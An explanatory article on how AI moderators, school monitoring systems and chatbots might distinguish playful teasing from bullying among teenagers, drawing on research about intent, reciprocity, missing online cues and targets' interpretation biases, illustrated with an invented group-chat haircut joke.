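# AI safeguards for telling teasing from bullying among adolescents

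## Teasing, bullying and where AI systems meet them

Teasing is provocation that comes with signs of play, such as a smile or an absurd exaggeration. Bullying is aggression that someone repeats, or is likely to repeat, against a young person who has trouble answering back. The same words can be teasing or bullying, and an onlooker can easily confuse the two. Andrews, Pakkal and Dawes (2024), in *Is teasing meant to be mean or nice?*, cite research in which teachers reported struggling to tell teasing from bullying, and note that children may go without support as a result. They add that online teasing lacks the physical and social cues young people use to judge whether a remark is playful or harmful.

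AI systems mostly encounter teasing and bullying in typed messages. Some filter what teenagers write to one another, others scan school accounts for signs of trouble, and chatbots respond to teenagers who describe a quarrel or share a joke. Each has to judge, often with little context, whether a rude remark is friendly, hurtful or part of a bullying campaign.

Bullying is common enough that telling it from teasing matters. In 2023, 19% of US high-school students reported being bullied at school and 16% reported being bullied electronically, according to the data page *Cyberbullying in U.S. Youth*. A student could report both. The figures come from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conducts every two years with a nationally representative sample, according to CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026). The 74, an education news site, reported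 that 20,000 students took part in 2023 and that bullying at school had risen by four percentage points since 2021. *Cyberbullying in U.S. Youth* also gives a much higher figure from the Pew Research Center, 46% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2022, but that counts cyberbullying at any time in their lives.

### What makes a remark a tease

*Just Teasing* (2001), a research review by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues, gives a standard definition. On their account, a tease contains a provocation, meaning a remark or act that would be rude or hostile at face value, about something relevant to the target (the person on the receiving end), such as their looks, habits or love life. It also carries playfulness markers, such as a smile, a sing-song voice, wild exaggeration or, in writing, an emoji. Any of these can signal that the teaser does not mean the remark literally, and without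 them the provocation is just an insult.

Andrews and Dawes describe a typical scene in a 2026 article for *The Conversation*. As a boy walks past a lunch table, one girl laughingly asks another if that isn't her boyfriend and tells her to go and kiss him. The rest of the table joins in with kissing noises. The teased girl smiles, blushes and tells them to stop, because he might hear. The scene meets every part of Keltner's definition of a tease. It is unclear whether the tease is kind, and the girl gives mixed signals by smiling while asking them to stop.

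The definition therefore covers a form of behaviour, whatever its effect on the target. Playful teasing is teasing that the target experiences as friendly or fun. Harmful teasing is teasing that hurts the target, regardless of the teaser's intent.

Teasing can be useful when it goes well. PREVNet's *The Difference Between Teasing and Bullying*, a Canadian guide for adults who work with children, notes that teasing can show closeness and can correct someone without a confrontation, as when friends mock a boy for talking with his mouth full. Teasing also gives people a mild way to express frustration, and adolescents use it to flirt. A safeguard that removed every provocation from teenagers' conversations would remove these benefits along with the cruelty.

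Researchers have used the word "teasing" inconsistently, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Andrews and colleagues found that some studies treat it as another word for bullying, or as one kind of it, while others treat it as affectionate banter. Many common questionnaires measure only how often teasing happens and what it is about (appearance, competence, family), so a pupil with a high score may be bullied or may be well liked and have friends who tease them. Their own survey of 437 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 found distinct attitudes towards teasing as aggression, as affection and as a sign of romantic interest. A dataset that gives all teasing the same label loses those differences before any model is trained on it.

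### What turns aggression into bullying

The usual criteria for bullying are intent to harm, repetition, and a power imbalance, meaning an advantage in status, numbers, strength, age or group membership that makes it hard for the target to respond. These criteria go back to Dan Olweus, the psychologist who began systematic research on bullying in Scandinavian schools in the 1970s.

Later researchers and agencies varied these criteria so much that their figures were hard to compare. In response, the CDC and the US Department of Education published a uniform definition in 2014, in CDC's *Bullying surveillance among youths*. It covers unwanted aggressive behaviour by another young person or group of young people that involves an observed or perceived power imbalance and has happened several times or is highly likely to happen again. It excludes abuse by adults, violence within the family and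 violence between dating partners, because the relationship between the parties differs in those cases. "Unwanted" refers to the target's wishes, and "perceived" means that someone's impression of a power imbalance counts, as well as an imbalance that an observer could confirm.

Bullying is one kind of peer victimization, which means being the target of aggression by other young people. A single punch between evenly matched rivals is peer victimization but not bullying. The distinction appears to matter to how people later see teasing. In the survey by Andrews and colleagues, students who remembered being bullied in adolescence were more likely to regard teasing as aggressive, while those who remembered aggression that fell short of bullying tended to regard it as affectionate. A study that combined the two experiences would have missed this difference. However, the students were recalling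 events from years earlier, and a correlation cannot show that the bullying changed their view.

Harmful teasing and bullying overlap, but they are not the same. Andrews and Dawes write that only some harmful teasing meets the criteria for bullying, which are a power difference, intent and repetition. Bullying also need not involve teasing. The cases below are invented.

| Invented case | Harmful teasing? | Bullying? |
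|---|---|---|
| Two friends mock each other's football skills, and both enjoy it | No | No |
| A girl jokes once about a close friend's stammer, sees that it hurts and stops | Yes | No |
| A popular group jokes every day about a classmate's hijab, knowing that she hates it | Yes | Yes |
| Older pupils keep shoving a younger boy out of his seat, with no pretence of joking | No | Yes |

The girl with the stammer has a real grievance even though nobody has bullied her. A system that looks only for bullying will miss it, and a system that reports her friend as a bully will be wrong. PREVNet's guide partly blurs the line between being hurt and being bullied, because it lists the target's distress among the signs that teasing has become bullying, along with hostile content, power, repetition and intent. Distress is good evidence that something is wrong, but almost none of the other signs are present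 in the girl's case.

### A haircut joke in a group chat

The definitions leave much to context. In an invented example, Sam posts a photo in a group chat of four 14-year-olds. Leo writes under it "who cut your hair, a lawnmower 💀", and Sam answers "lol".

Leo's message is a tease by Keltner's definition because it provokes Sam, concerns his appearance, and carries two markers of playfulness. The lawnmower is an obvious exaggeration, and teenagers commonly use the skull to mean they are dying of laughter. But the chat excerpt doesn't show whether Leo and Sam are close friends, whether Sam made fun of Leo's shoes that morning, or whether Sam has already heard several jokes about the haircut this week. Two other people are in the chat, and their silence could mean that they found the joke dull or that they are laughing about Sam somewhere else.

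The subject of a tease is a weak clue to whether it is bullying. PREVNet warns that teasing about physical appearance is almost always hostile and hurtful, because looks strongly affect social acceptance and are outside a person's control. A haircut is a borderline case because it is part of Sam's appearance, but Sam could choose another one, and hair grows back. If Sam's hair were thin because of an illness, the same message would be much crueller, and only someone who knew about the illness could tell.

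Sam's "lol" is a weak hint too. Sam may really be laughing, or may just want to end an embarrassing moment quickly. PREVNet notes that some children, boys especially, may not show that their feelings are hurt. The title of Andrews and Dawes's *I Laughed Along for Years But Hated It Inside* (2025), an interview study in which university students looked back on teasing in their adolescence, describes the same concealment.

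### How children come to see teasing as play

At 14, Leo and Sam are old enough to understand that an insult can be friendly. Andrews and Dawes report that younger children almost always interpret teasing as harmful, and that young people only begin to recognise that it can be playful in adolescence. *Just kidding*, a review of the evolutionary roots of teasing by Eckert, Winkler and Cartmill (2020), places the change slightly earlier, among "older children and adolescents".

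Their explanation is that playful teasing requires both sides to infer a good deal about what the other is thinking. The teaser has to predict how the target will react. The target has to see past a mildly unpleasant remark and recognize that the teaser means well, quickly enough to laugh. A child who takes the words at face value hears only the unpleasant part. PREVNet therefore warns adults that younger children may not understand teasing, particularly sarcasm.

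Eckert and colleagues describe observational and interview studies by the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy and coworkers, who found playful teasing in infants as young as eight months. The babies held out an object and snatched it back as the parent reached for it, made a show of attempting something forbidden, or disrupted what someone else was doing, all while smiling and watching for a reaction. These findings only appear to contradict the other evidence, because wordless play with a devoted parent is different from verbal teasing among peers. A seven-year-old who hears a classmate call her haircut stupid has to interpret words from someone whose goodwill she cannot take for granted.

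In the infant studies, babies repeated their teases several times when the parent enjoyed them, but rarely repeated an act that had caused distress. Even at that age, the response to distress separates play from something worse, and adults apply the same test to teenagers.

The developmental evidence matters for AI systems because the likely effect of a message depends on the recipient's age. If Leo had sent the lawnmower joke to a seven-year-old boy, it would have been safer for a system to guess that the boy was hurt. But a system should not assume that teasing becomes harmless once a child reaches adolescence. A 14-year-old who can recognise that teasing is sometimes playful can still misread a particular joke, or read it correctly and be hurt.

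### Who decides whether it was bullying

Suppose Sam was hurt, but Leo honestly thought Sam found the joke funny. Researchers disagree about whether this can count as bullying because they differ on whose perspective the definition should adopt.

Justin Patchin, who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center in the United States, holds that bullying must be deliberate. In a 2014 post, he described how his adult friends tease, mock and exclude one another, and suggested that a standard survey question about mean or hurtful names would wrongly count this as bullying. NetFamilyNews, commenting on the post, said the adults' behaviour was not very different from that of teenage friends online.

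Cyberbullying Research Center's *The Case for Including Intent in a Definition of Bullying*, also by Patchin, answers several colleagues who had challenged him at a conference. Stan Davis argued that an act is bullying if it hurt someone, or if the person responsible should have known that it could. Elizabeth Englander objected that a definition based on intent requires teachers to work out what pupils are thinking. Patchin replied that a teacher can tell the pupil that the behaviour is hurting someone and see whether it continues. If it does, he argued, it is clearly intentional. This test is useful because it relies on conduct over time, which a message log can record, instead of a guess about the pupil's state of mind.

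Patchin himself describes a gap in the test. He imagines repeatedly making what he thinks is a funny remark to someone who laughs along but is secretly very hurt, and nobody tells him. In his view, the remark is mean or rude and should stop, but it becomes bullying only if he continues after learning of the harm. The target or a bystander therefore has to speak up before the behavior can count as bullying, and an outnumbered teenager may have good reason not to.

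Lori Ernsperger gave Patchin a harder, hypothetical case, in which teammates harass a 16-year-old tennis player with diabetes for a year about his visits to the school nurse and his snack breaks. He stops going to the nurse and eventually leaves the team, and the school declines to act because the others "did not mean it". Ernsperger, whose concern was the harassment of students with disabilities, argues that it is enough that the conduct was unwelcome. Patchin finds that standard too broad, since spilling hot tea on someone is also unwelcome, but he agrees that the school should have stepped in, whatever the behaviour is called. He also allows that behaviour counts as intentional if a reasonable person would have known it was harmful. This is a large concession, because it judges the teammates by what they should have realised rather than by what they say they were thinking, which is close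 to what Davis had proposed. It also helps with an objection from one of the post's readers, that a bully can simply lie about intent.

*Playful Banter or Bullying?* (2014), a reply by the US research organisation Child Trends to Patchin's post about his friends, starts from the target's experience. Its author had worked with Scott Gest and Philip Rodkin on a study that asked pupils in the first, third and fifth grades who bullied whom in their class and, separately, who their friends were. The researchers combined the answers to find pairs that classmates frequently named as bully and victim. Neither child named the other as a friend in 56% of these pairs, both did in 13%, and only one did in 31%. In that last group, the child who named the other as a friend was significantly more likely to be the supposed bully.

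The author suggests that some of these "bullies" may believe they are joking with a friend, while the target and the rest of the class see it differently. The author acknowledges that the numbers are consistent with this interpretation but don't establish it. A child might also claim a classmate as a friend to look popular or to excuse mistreating him. The pupils were in elementary school, at ages when children tend to find teasing hurtful, so the percentages may not apply to 14-year-olds. The study does show that one child's claim of friendship, if the other doesn't share it, is poor evidence that he isn't bullying the other.

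Child Trends then argues for separating bullying someone from being bullied, because one can happen without the other. The author recalls classmates who nicknamed her "Little Debbie", after a brand of snack cakes, because she was short. She still cringes when someone calls her Debbie by mistake, even though that person isn't bullying her. She adds that answers to the broad survey question about mean names, despite its faults, correlate with lower school achievement and a higher risk of depression and anxiety. She advises listening to young people who say that someone has bullied them, and supporting them, without assuming that anyone meant harm or deserves punishment.

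Patchin could accept most of that advice, since he also wants adults to stop unintended harm. The dispute is sharpest when the label "bullying" decides both whether Leo is punished and whether Sam gets help. Leo's intent matters for punishment, because it would be unfair to discipline him for a hurt he could not have foreseen, but it is almost irrelevant to whether Sam should get help. It is better to ask separately whether the teaser did something blameworthy and whether the target needs support.

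Neither answer is easy to observe. One can ask the target how a remark felt, but a target may laugh along, and past experience affects how each child interprets an ambiguous remark. Child Trends treats this variation as a reason to listen to each child. The variation also means that nobody can tell a joke's effect from its wording alone.

### Moderator, school monitor and chatbot

An AI system can have different roles when Leo sends his message, and its role determines which of those questions it has to answer.

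An AI system may moderate messages between teenagers on a social network, game or messaging service. It may hide a message, warn the sender or refer the matter to a human reviewer. It has Leo's exact words and possibly the chat history, including whether Sam teases back and whether anyone has asked Leo to stop, but it usually has no record of what happened at lunch. Its actions mainly affect the sender, so it first has to judge whether the sender is to blame. If it warns Leo over a joke that Sam enjoyed, both of them will notice the mistake.

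A system that monitors school accounts scans pupils' email, documents and chats on school-provided services and alerts staff when something looks worrying. It would pick up the lawnmower joke only if the four friends were using a school account. The system does not have to decide alone whether the joke is bullying, because a counsellor who receives the alert can take Sam aside and ask, as PREVNet recommends when an adult is unsure whether teasing hurts. But the alert also involves adults who have the power to punish. Staff may use its label both to support Sam and to discipline Leo, the two uses that Patchin and Child Trends disagree about.

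A chatbot talks with one teenager at a time. Sam might paste in the exchange and ask whether Leo was being mean, or Leo might ask for a funnier line about the haircut. The chatbot gets only one person's account and normally cannot check it with anyone else. But it can ask Sam whether the joke stung and whether it keeps happening, which a moderating system cannot learn from "lol". The main question with Sam is how to offer support, and a useful answer need not include a verdict on Leo. Leo may not have sent the joke yet, and Sam is not in that conversation.

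## What the teaser intends and what the target understands

Suppose Leo meant the lawnmower joke kindly. He likes Sam, doesn't mind the haircut and wants to make the group chat laugh. But Sam spent the previous year at a school where a group of boys made remarks about Sam's looks most days. To Sam, the message looks like the start of the same thing. Sam types "lol" and wears a hat to school the next day.

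People use "intent" to mean the intention to provoke, the intention to hurt, or the intention the target perceives. Leo intended to provoke Sam, because a tease needs a provocation. He did not intend to hurt Sam, but Sam thought he did. Kind and cruel teasing both involve an intention to provoke, so detecting it does little to help a system tell them apart. Most definitions of bullying use the intention to hurt as a criterion. Sam's perception of Leo's intention may be mistaken, but it strongly affects how Sam feels.

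### How teasers and targets rate the same tease

Leo would probably assume that Sam knew he was joking. Kruger, Gordon and Kuban, in *Intentions in Teasing* (2006), tested whether targets recognise a teaser's goodwill, and expected two obstacles. People tend to overestimate how clearly they have expressed what they mean, so a target may not realise that the teaser is joking. People also give themselves more credit for good intentions than they give others, so even a target who knows the teaser is joking may not care much.

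The second idea came from earlier work by Kruger and Gilovich, in which volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water and earned more for charity the longer they lasted. The volunteers judged their own altruism by how long they had meant to last, while people who watched them on video judged it by how long they actually lasted.

In the first of five studies on teasing, Kruger and colleagues visited 35 pairs of roommates at the University of Illinois. One roommate in each pair, chosen at random, wrote about a time he or she had teased the other. Both then privately rated how humorous, light-hearted, mean, hurtful and annoying the tease was. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 11, where a higher score meant a more favourable view. Targets saw the teases somewhat less favourably than teasers did, with an average score of 6.82 compared with 7.77. The roommates' scores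 correlated at 0.55, so a tease that one thought harsh tended to get a lower score from the other as well.

The teasers had picked the incidents and may have picked their funnier ones. To address this, the second study asked 35 heterosexual couples, aged 18 to 36, to rate four teases each, two recalled by the teaser and two by the target. Who had recalled the tease made no difference. Targets again gave slightly lower scores than teasers, 7.97 against 8.23 when the man had teased the woman and 7.71 against 8.27 when the woman had teased the man.

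The couples also rated the intention behind each tease. No teaser rated their own intentions below the midpoint of the scale, and targets rated those intentions less favourably. The more a couple disagreed about the intention, the more they disagreed about the tease. Teasers also thought it more important than targets did that they had been joking, but in this study that difference did not account for the disagreement about the tease.

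The gap was much wider in the third study, in which 87 students recalled either teasing a friend or relative or being teased by one. Teasers averaged 8.49 and targets 6.53. But the two groups described different events, and targets may remember the jokes that hurt while teasers remember the ones that went well. Kruger and colleagues doubt that this selective memory explains the result, because the choice of incident had not mattered among the couples, but it could still have widened the gap.

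Teasing about appearance produced the largest disagreement in that study, with an average of 8.78 from teasers and 5.59 from targets. For teasing about behaviour, such as a sister's spelling, the averages were 7.90 and 7.21. The appearance figures fit PREVNet's warning about jokes on looks, and they would put Leo's haircut joke in the riskiest category. But they come from nine teasers and eleven targets, and the researchers had not planned the comparison and advised caution.

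Two coders who did not know the hypothesis also judged how mean each tease was. The meaner they thought it was, the lower the targets' scores and the higher the teasers' scores. If this result holds up, the jokes that look worst to an outsider are the ones teasers like best. The researchers said the finding needed to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

### When teasers explain themselves, and when they mean harm

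If targets judge a tease harshly because they can't see the goodwill behind it, an explanation should help. In the fourth study, 315 students described a tease they had made, and half also explained what they had meant by it. Another 315 students each read one description and rated the tease. Without the explanation, readers rated the tease 1.00 points lower than the teaser did (6.61 against 7.61). With it, the gap was 0.73 points (6.79 against 7.52).

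The improvement was small and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The readers were also students who hadn't been teased themselves, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an explanation would comfort a target. Kruger and colleagues had thought it might backfire, because an insult followed by a declaration of goodwill can seem insincere. If Leo added "only joking, it looks good", Sam might feel a little better, or might wonder why Leo had to say so.

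The fifth study varied the teaser's intention. The researchers brought 171 students to a laboratory in groups of three and interviewed each group for about ten minutes, with questions about favourite films and embarrassing moments. One student, the teaser, then wrote a short description of another. The researchers told some teasers to give the person a playful ribbing, as they would someone they liked, and others to bring the person down a peg. Afterwards the teaser, the target and the third student, a neutral observer, all read the description and rated it.

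Of the five studies, this one is the most like a group chat, because the target had only written words to go on. When the teasers meant well, they and their targets rated the tease almost identically, at 2.56 and 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 5. When the teasers meant to be unkind, targets rated the tease more favorably than the teasers did, at 1.81 versus 1.39.

Judgements of intention followed a similar pattern. Teasers' average rating of their own intentions fell from 2.94 under the kind instructions to 1.46 under the unkind ones, a drop of 1.48 points. Targets' average rating of those intentions fell from 2.69 to 2.10, a drop of 0.59 points, which is less than half the drop in teasers' ratings.

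The neutral observers' ratings did not differ significantly from the targets' under either set of instructions. Much like those observers, an AI system that reads a message between teenagers has the words and perhaps some background, but no access to what the writer was thinking.

The researchers also asked teasers and targets to rate, from 0 to 10, how far the writer's "just kidding" made the negative remarks acceptable. Teasers given the unkind instructions averaged 5.85, while their targets averaged 3.10. Those teasers accepted the excuse at least as readily as the well-meaning ones, who averaged 5.19. A teenager's sincere belief that joking excuses a remark is therefore weak evidence that the remark was kind.

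Teasers in the earlier studies may simply have been making themselves look good. Kruger and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point out that it cannot explain why the unkind teasers judged their own teasing more harshly than their targets did. That reply is only partly convincing, because the unkind teasers were following instructions and so had less to be ashamed of than someone who had mocked a friend unprompted.

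Almost all the participants were university students. The researchers suspected the gap might be slightly bigger among younger people, who find it harder to take another person's perspective, but they did not test this. The studies therefore give good reason to expect that 14-year-old teasers and targets will often disagree, but they do not show how often or by how much.

### What typed messages leave out

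In person, Leo could have grinned or put on a silly voice. Miers, Sumter and colleagues, in *Interpretation bias in Online and Offline Social Environments* (2020), note that gestures, intonation and facial expressions often tell people whether a remark is sarcastic or serious, and that text without them may be more ambiguous. They cite 2005 research by Kruger, Epley and colleagues on how well tone comes across in e-mail. Someone who gets "K" in reply to a cinema invitation may see a lack of enthusiasm when the sender was only in a hurry.

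British teenagers describe the same problem. In *I feel like everyone does it* (Steer, Betts and colleagues, 2020), 28 pupils aged 11 to 15 discussed humour, banter and cyberbullying in seven focus groups. The researchers used "banter" because that is what British pupils call teasing. The pupils understood it as mockery between friends that nobody means seriously, and they often spoke of a line that a joke should not cross.

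Pupils in all seven groups mentioned the missing cues. A girl in Year 7 (age 11 to 12) said that you can't put your expression into a text message, so the other person wonders whether you were being mean or funny. A Year 9 boy recalled group chats in which someone made what he thought was an obvious joke, and the person it was about argued back to disprove it.

A Year 8 girl gave the example closest to the case of Leo and Sam. She thought cyberbullying was more common than face-to-face bullying because people can do it without meaning to. She said someone can make a joke that fits their own sense of humour and never find out that it upset the person it was about. By her use of the word, Leo could be a cyberbully without knowing it, which conflicts with definitions that require intent.

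One way the pupils made their meaning clearer was to add an emoji. A Year 7 girl said that "you're such an idiot" with a laughing face could be a joke, while the same words alone could be taken badly. A Year 9 boy thought that emojis helped but did not come close to expressing what someone feels in real life. Steer and colleagues agree that emojis are unreliable, and cite research in which they became more ambiguous when people read them with text.

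Another was to make the joke in person first. A Year 8 girl said that a joke would count as banter online if you had already made it face to face, but that the other person might not see it that way if it first appeared online. This habit makes the chat harder for AI systems to interpret. The friends may have laughed together about the haircut at lunch, and the chat would then contain only the repeat, which looks to an outsider like an unprompted insult.

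Pupils also said that friends know where the line is because they know about each other's lives. A Year 10 girl said a stranger would not know about someone's home life or mental health, and a Year 9 girl pointed out that people are insecure about different things. In the example, Leo knows Sam well enough to joke but has never heard about the previous school, so his joke can cross the line even though he means well.

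These accounts come from pupils of the right age, in their own words, which the American studies lack. But the 28 pupils, 20 of them girls, came from only two schools in the English Midlands, and staff had approached pupils who might be willing to talk about the subject. Steer and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to misread banter online than face to face. That is plausible, and the pupils clearly believed it, but focus groups can't measure how often people misread banter in either setting.

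By contrast, in the hyperpersonal model of online communication, as Miers and colleagues describe it, people tend to fill in missing cues favourably. They cite a study in which socially anxious adults thought an acquaintance was less likely to judge them badly in an online conversation than face to face. The two views are compatible if missing cues leave more room for the reader's expectations, which can be positive or negative.

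### Why one target laughs and another is hurt

Psychologists often use the social information processing model, which Crick and Dodge set out in its standard form in 1994, to describe how expectations affect understanding. *The Social Cognitions of Victims of Bullying* (Kellij, Lodder and colleagues, 2022) summarises its six steps. A person notices certain cues, interprets them, settles on a goal, thinks of possible responses, chooses one and carries it out. Memories and beliefs about other people influence every step, and each new experience adds to them.

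In the invented chat, Sam notices the skull emoji and the silence of the other two members. Sam interprets these as mockery, wants the moment to end without a fight, considers retorting or not replying, and chooses "lol". Another 14-year-old with a happier history might notice the absurd lawnmower first, find it funny and also type "lol". The chat log records only the final step, which is the same in both cases.

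Kellij and colleagues reviewed 142 studies of how bullied children and adolescents notice and interpret social information. Participants were 11 years old on average. Bullied children tended to think worse of their peers in general and to interpret situations more negatively. In one study, bullied children played a computer ball-tossing game and underestimated how many throws they had received, whether or not the other players had left them out.

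The reviewers compared three explanations of how bullying might affect these judgements. Bullied children might watch for threats to avoid further harm, look for friendly signals to repair relationships, or become numb to social signals. The evidence best fitted the first explanation. But most of the studies did not include friendly signals, so they could hardly have shown that bullied children look for them.

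Results on hostile intent were mixed. In a study of 478 American children, those whom classmates named as victims were more likely to see hostility in ambiguous situations. A study of 635 American children found no such link for those who suffered relational aggression, such as exclusion and rumours. The reviewers considered the quality of the studies generally unsatisfactory, scoring it 8.5 out of 16 on average. The tendency is probably real but far from universal.

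A child whom classmates mock every day is often right to expect mockery, so the tendency should also not be treated as a lack of social skill. The review found no consistent link between being bullied and a poorer ability to empathise with or understand others. Researchers usually measure interpretation with made-up situations that have no correct answer, so a gloomy answer shows what a child expects, but not that the child is wrong. Sam is mistaken about Leo, but would have been right about the boys at the previous school.

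Beliefs about teasing in general have a similar but weak connection with the past. Andrews and colleagues developed the Teasing Attitudes Scale for their survey of Canadian students. Respondents rate their agreement, from 0 to 4, with 11 statements about why students tease others. Four statements give aggressive reasons, such as hurting someone's feelings, four give affectionate ones, such as being light-hearted, and three concern romantic interest.

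The link between remembered bullying and the aggressive reasons was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.12 (0 would mean no association). Past bullying, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 4% of the differences between students' scores. Students who had been less satisfied with their social lives in adolescence also saw teasing as more aggressive. Girls who had been less popular did too, but popularity made no clear difference among boys.

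Some students remembered aggression short of bullying and saw teasing as affectionate. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the aggressors may often have been friends who were kind at other times, and that this led the students to see some roughness as part of being close. This is a guess, because the study did not ask who the aggressors were.

Students who saw aggressive motives in teasing could also see affectionate ones. Scores for aggressive and affectionate teasing had a correlation of only −0.16, so a student's view of one was a weak predictor of their view of the other. The scale measures views of teasing in general, without distinguishing online from face-to-face teasing. Knowing about Sam's previous school would not enable a system to predict how Sam would take a particular joke.

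Social anxiety, a strong fear of being judged by others, appears to matter too. In *Reactions to Teasing in Social Anxiety*, Nowakowski and Antony (2013) asked 90 undergraduates to read short teasing scenes and imagine themselves as the target. The 56 with high social anxiety thought the teasing was more malicious and expected to feel worse than the 34 with low social anxiety did. They were also more likely to say they would change whatever the joke was about, for instance by dressing differently if teased about their clothes.

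The amount of teasing the students remembered from childhood partly explained the group differences in feelings and willingness to change. The students were reacting to imagined scenes, but their reactions suggest a harm that a message log would not show. Sam's hat is an example, because nobody in the chat would connect it with the joke.

Two studies that Miers and colleagues describe tested the same idea online. In one, students with high or low social anxiety imagined ambiguous events on Facebook, such as someone leaving a jokey comment on one of their posts. The anxious students interpreted these events much more negatively, by 1.38 standard deviations. In the other, 215 undergraduates read ambiguous text messages from a friend, and the correlation between social anxiety and negative interpretation was weak, at 0.14. The first study compared students from the two ends of the anxiety scale,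 which tends to make differences look bigger.

Miers and colleagues surveyed 324 students aged 18 to 25 and found that those who interpreted ambiguous online situations negatively also reported more online victimization. This held after they allowed for social anxiety and for how the students interpreted face-to-face situations. A single survey can't show which came first. Victimization may teach people to expect the worst, and expecting the worst may lead people to behave in ways that provoke others. People who expect the worst may also count more ambiguous messages as attacks when they fill in the questionnaire.

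None of this justifies taking a complaint less seriously because the teenager making it is anxious or has been bullied before. Such a teenager may be more likely to misread a friendly joke, but the misreading still hurts, and they may also be more likely to be the target of unfriendly jokes.

### Would reading intent settle the matter?

A system could tell whether a tease is harmless by reading the teaser's intent only if the teaser has a definite intention, the system can work out what it is, and a tease does no harm when the teaser means well.

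Teasers often have a definite intention, as Leo does in the example. But one remark can be meant to amuse the group, show affection and put a friend down a little. Intentions are also hard to establish afterwards. In the study where teasers explained themselves, more than nine in ten rated their own intentions above the midpoint of the scale. Perhaps most teasing is kind, or perhaps people remember and describe their own teasing as kinder than it was. Steer and colleagues cite interviews in which 15-year-olds with experience of cyberbullying said that people did it mainly as a joke and meant no harm. If a developer used teasers' own accounts to label training data, the classifier would reproduce their excuses along with their honest explanations.

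Whether a system could infer the teaser's intention depends on the information it has. Leo's message would read the same if he despised Sam, so no reader could tell from it alone whether he did. The neutral observers in the laboratory, who had also sat through the interview, did no better than the targets. The task may still be possible, because a system might have months of conversation that those observers lacked. How well current models infer intent from such material is a separate, empirical question.

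A well-meant tease can still do harm, and better technology would not change that. A system with perfect access to Leo's mind would find no wish to hurt anyone and would classify the joke as harmless, even though it had left Sam looking for a hat.

A defender of the argument could reply that Sam is hurt only because of a misunderstanding, and that the hurt would disappear if Sam learned what Leo meant. Sometimes it would, and telling Sam might then be the kindest thing to do. But most of the gap in ratings remained when readers knew the teaser's reasons, even though the readers had nothing at stake. Some jokes also hurt without any misunderstanding. A girl who stammers may know that her friend is fond of her and still hate hearing a joke about her stammer.

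A tease meant to be cruel may not hurt if the target misses the malice, as many targets in the laboratory seem to have done. It would still be a mistake to dismiss such a tease as harmless, since a teaser who wanted to hurt someone and failed may try again.

Knowing reliably what Leo intended would still help a moderator decide whether to warn him, but the moderator would also need to find out how Sam feels.

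### Traces of intent in a message log

Intent does leave some evidence in text, though all of it is open to pretence or misreading. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trace | What it suggests | How a teaser can fake it | How a reader can misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laughing or skull emoji | The remark is a joke | By adding one to a sincere insult | The target thinks the sender is laughing at them |
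| "jk" or "just banter" | The sender means no harm | By adding it only after someone objects | A sincere clarification looks like an excuse |
| Wild exaggeration ("a lawnmower") | The sender does not mean it literally | By exaggerating a feature that the target is known to hate | The target hears only the criticism underneath |
| A reference to a shared joke | The two are on familiar terms | By presenting an old humiliation as a shared joke | An outsider who missed the original sees a bare insult |
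| A message to someone else ("watch, he'll cry") | The sender wants to hurt the target | By telling others "he loves it" to create a friendly record | Boasting or sarcasm looks like a real plan |
| An apology after the target objects | The hurt was unintended | By apologising in the chat and carrying on elsewhere | A brief "sorry" looks sarcastic |
| More of the same after the target objects | The sender wants to hurt, or doesn't care | By cropping a screenshot to make a friend look cruel | The sender had not seen the objection, or "stop" was part of the game |

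Signs of joking inside a single message are the easiest to fake, because an emoji or a "jk" takes no effort to add. People who want others to think well of them also tend to use these signs, including both kind friends and careful bullies. Pupils in the British focus groups described "just banter" as something people say to stay out of trouble.

Private messages about the target can reveal much more about the sender's intent, since the sender has less reason to hide it. However, a moderation system would have to read more of teenagers' private conversations to find these messages, and it would still miss anything said on another app or in person. A chatbot talking to Sam would see them only if somebody shared them.

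A teaser's response to an objection is usually better evidence of intent than anything in the original joke. It is harder to fake, because a teaser who wants to continue has to ignore a clear request. A Year 8 girl in the study by Steer and colleagues said that a joke goes too far when someone has asked you to stop and you carry on. Patchin's test for intent also relies on how the teaser responds to an objection.

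But this evidence exists only if somebody objects. Sam wrote "lol", so Leo never got the information that would have made him stop. If Leo makes another haircut joke tomorrow, the log will show him repeating something Sam appeared to enjoy.

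## Reciprocity, friendship and the target's reaction

Suppose Sam had answered the lawnmower joke with "says the boy in his dad's shoes". Most onlookers would find that more reassuring than "lol", because Sam has joined in. Reciprocity is the degree to which both parties tease each other and both are free to stop it. Anyone with the chat log can count how often each teases the other, but nobody can be sure that Sam is free to stop it until Sam asks Leo to stop.

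Friends often tease each other, but a friendship can be lopsided, with one girl making all the jokes and the other always being their subject. Teasing back is also an unreliable sign of consent. Sam might happily trade jokes about shoes but not want anyone to mention hair, and a shy boy might enjoy his friends' jokes about him without ever making one. Two pupils who loathe each other can insult each other equally often, but this is mutual aggression, not play. Neither may feel able to back down first.

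Andrews and Dawes advise young people that the target should feel comfortable enough to ask for the teasing to end, and that it should then end right away. They describe playful teasing as "often" reciprocal, so it can still be playful when the target, like the shy boy, doesn't tease back.

### What students remember

Their advice draws partly on the interview study by Andrews and Dawes, who asked 27 university students in Ontario, aged 18 to 25, to recall one episode of teasing from adolescence that had felt harmful and one that had felt playful. They then asked about the details and setting of each episode. They identified six themes: reciprocity versus repetition, the role of power, factors that worsen the harm, how the target's and teaser's responses affect each other, the social skills teasing requires, and its lasting impact.

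When reading a chat, it is useful to distinguish reciprocal teasing from teasing that repeatedly targets one person. Two friends who tease each other take turns as the target. When the same person is the target every time, even mild jokes can wear them down. Andrews and Dawes warn that repeated teasing about seemingly harmless topics is more likely to hurt.

The theme about responses helps explain why laughter is poor evidence that the target enjoys the teasing. The student whose words became the study's title had laughed along for years while hating it inside. A teaser who hears laughter has good reason to think the joke worked and to make another.

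The researchers also used the interviews to draw up profiles of harmful and playful teasing. Harmful teasing often touched on something sensitive, such as sexuality, ethnicity or religion, and might involve a difference in power. Playful teasing often took place between close friends and had a positive motive, such as encouraging someone. But the profiles overlapped substantially. The students thought that friends should know which subjects to avoid, yet a friend's jokes could still hurt, particularly because friends know each other's weak spots.

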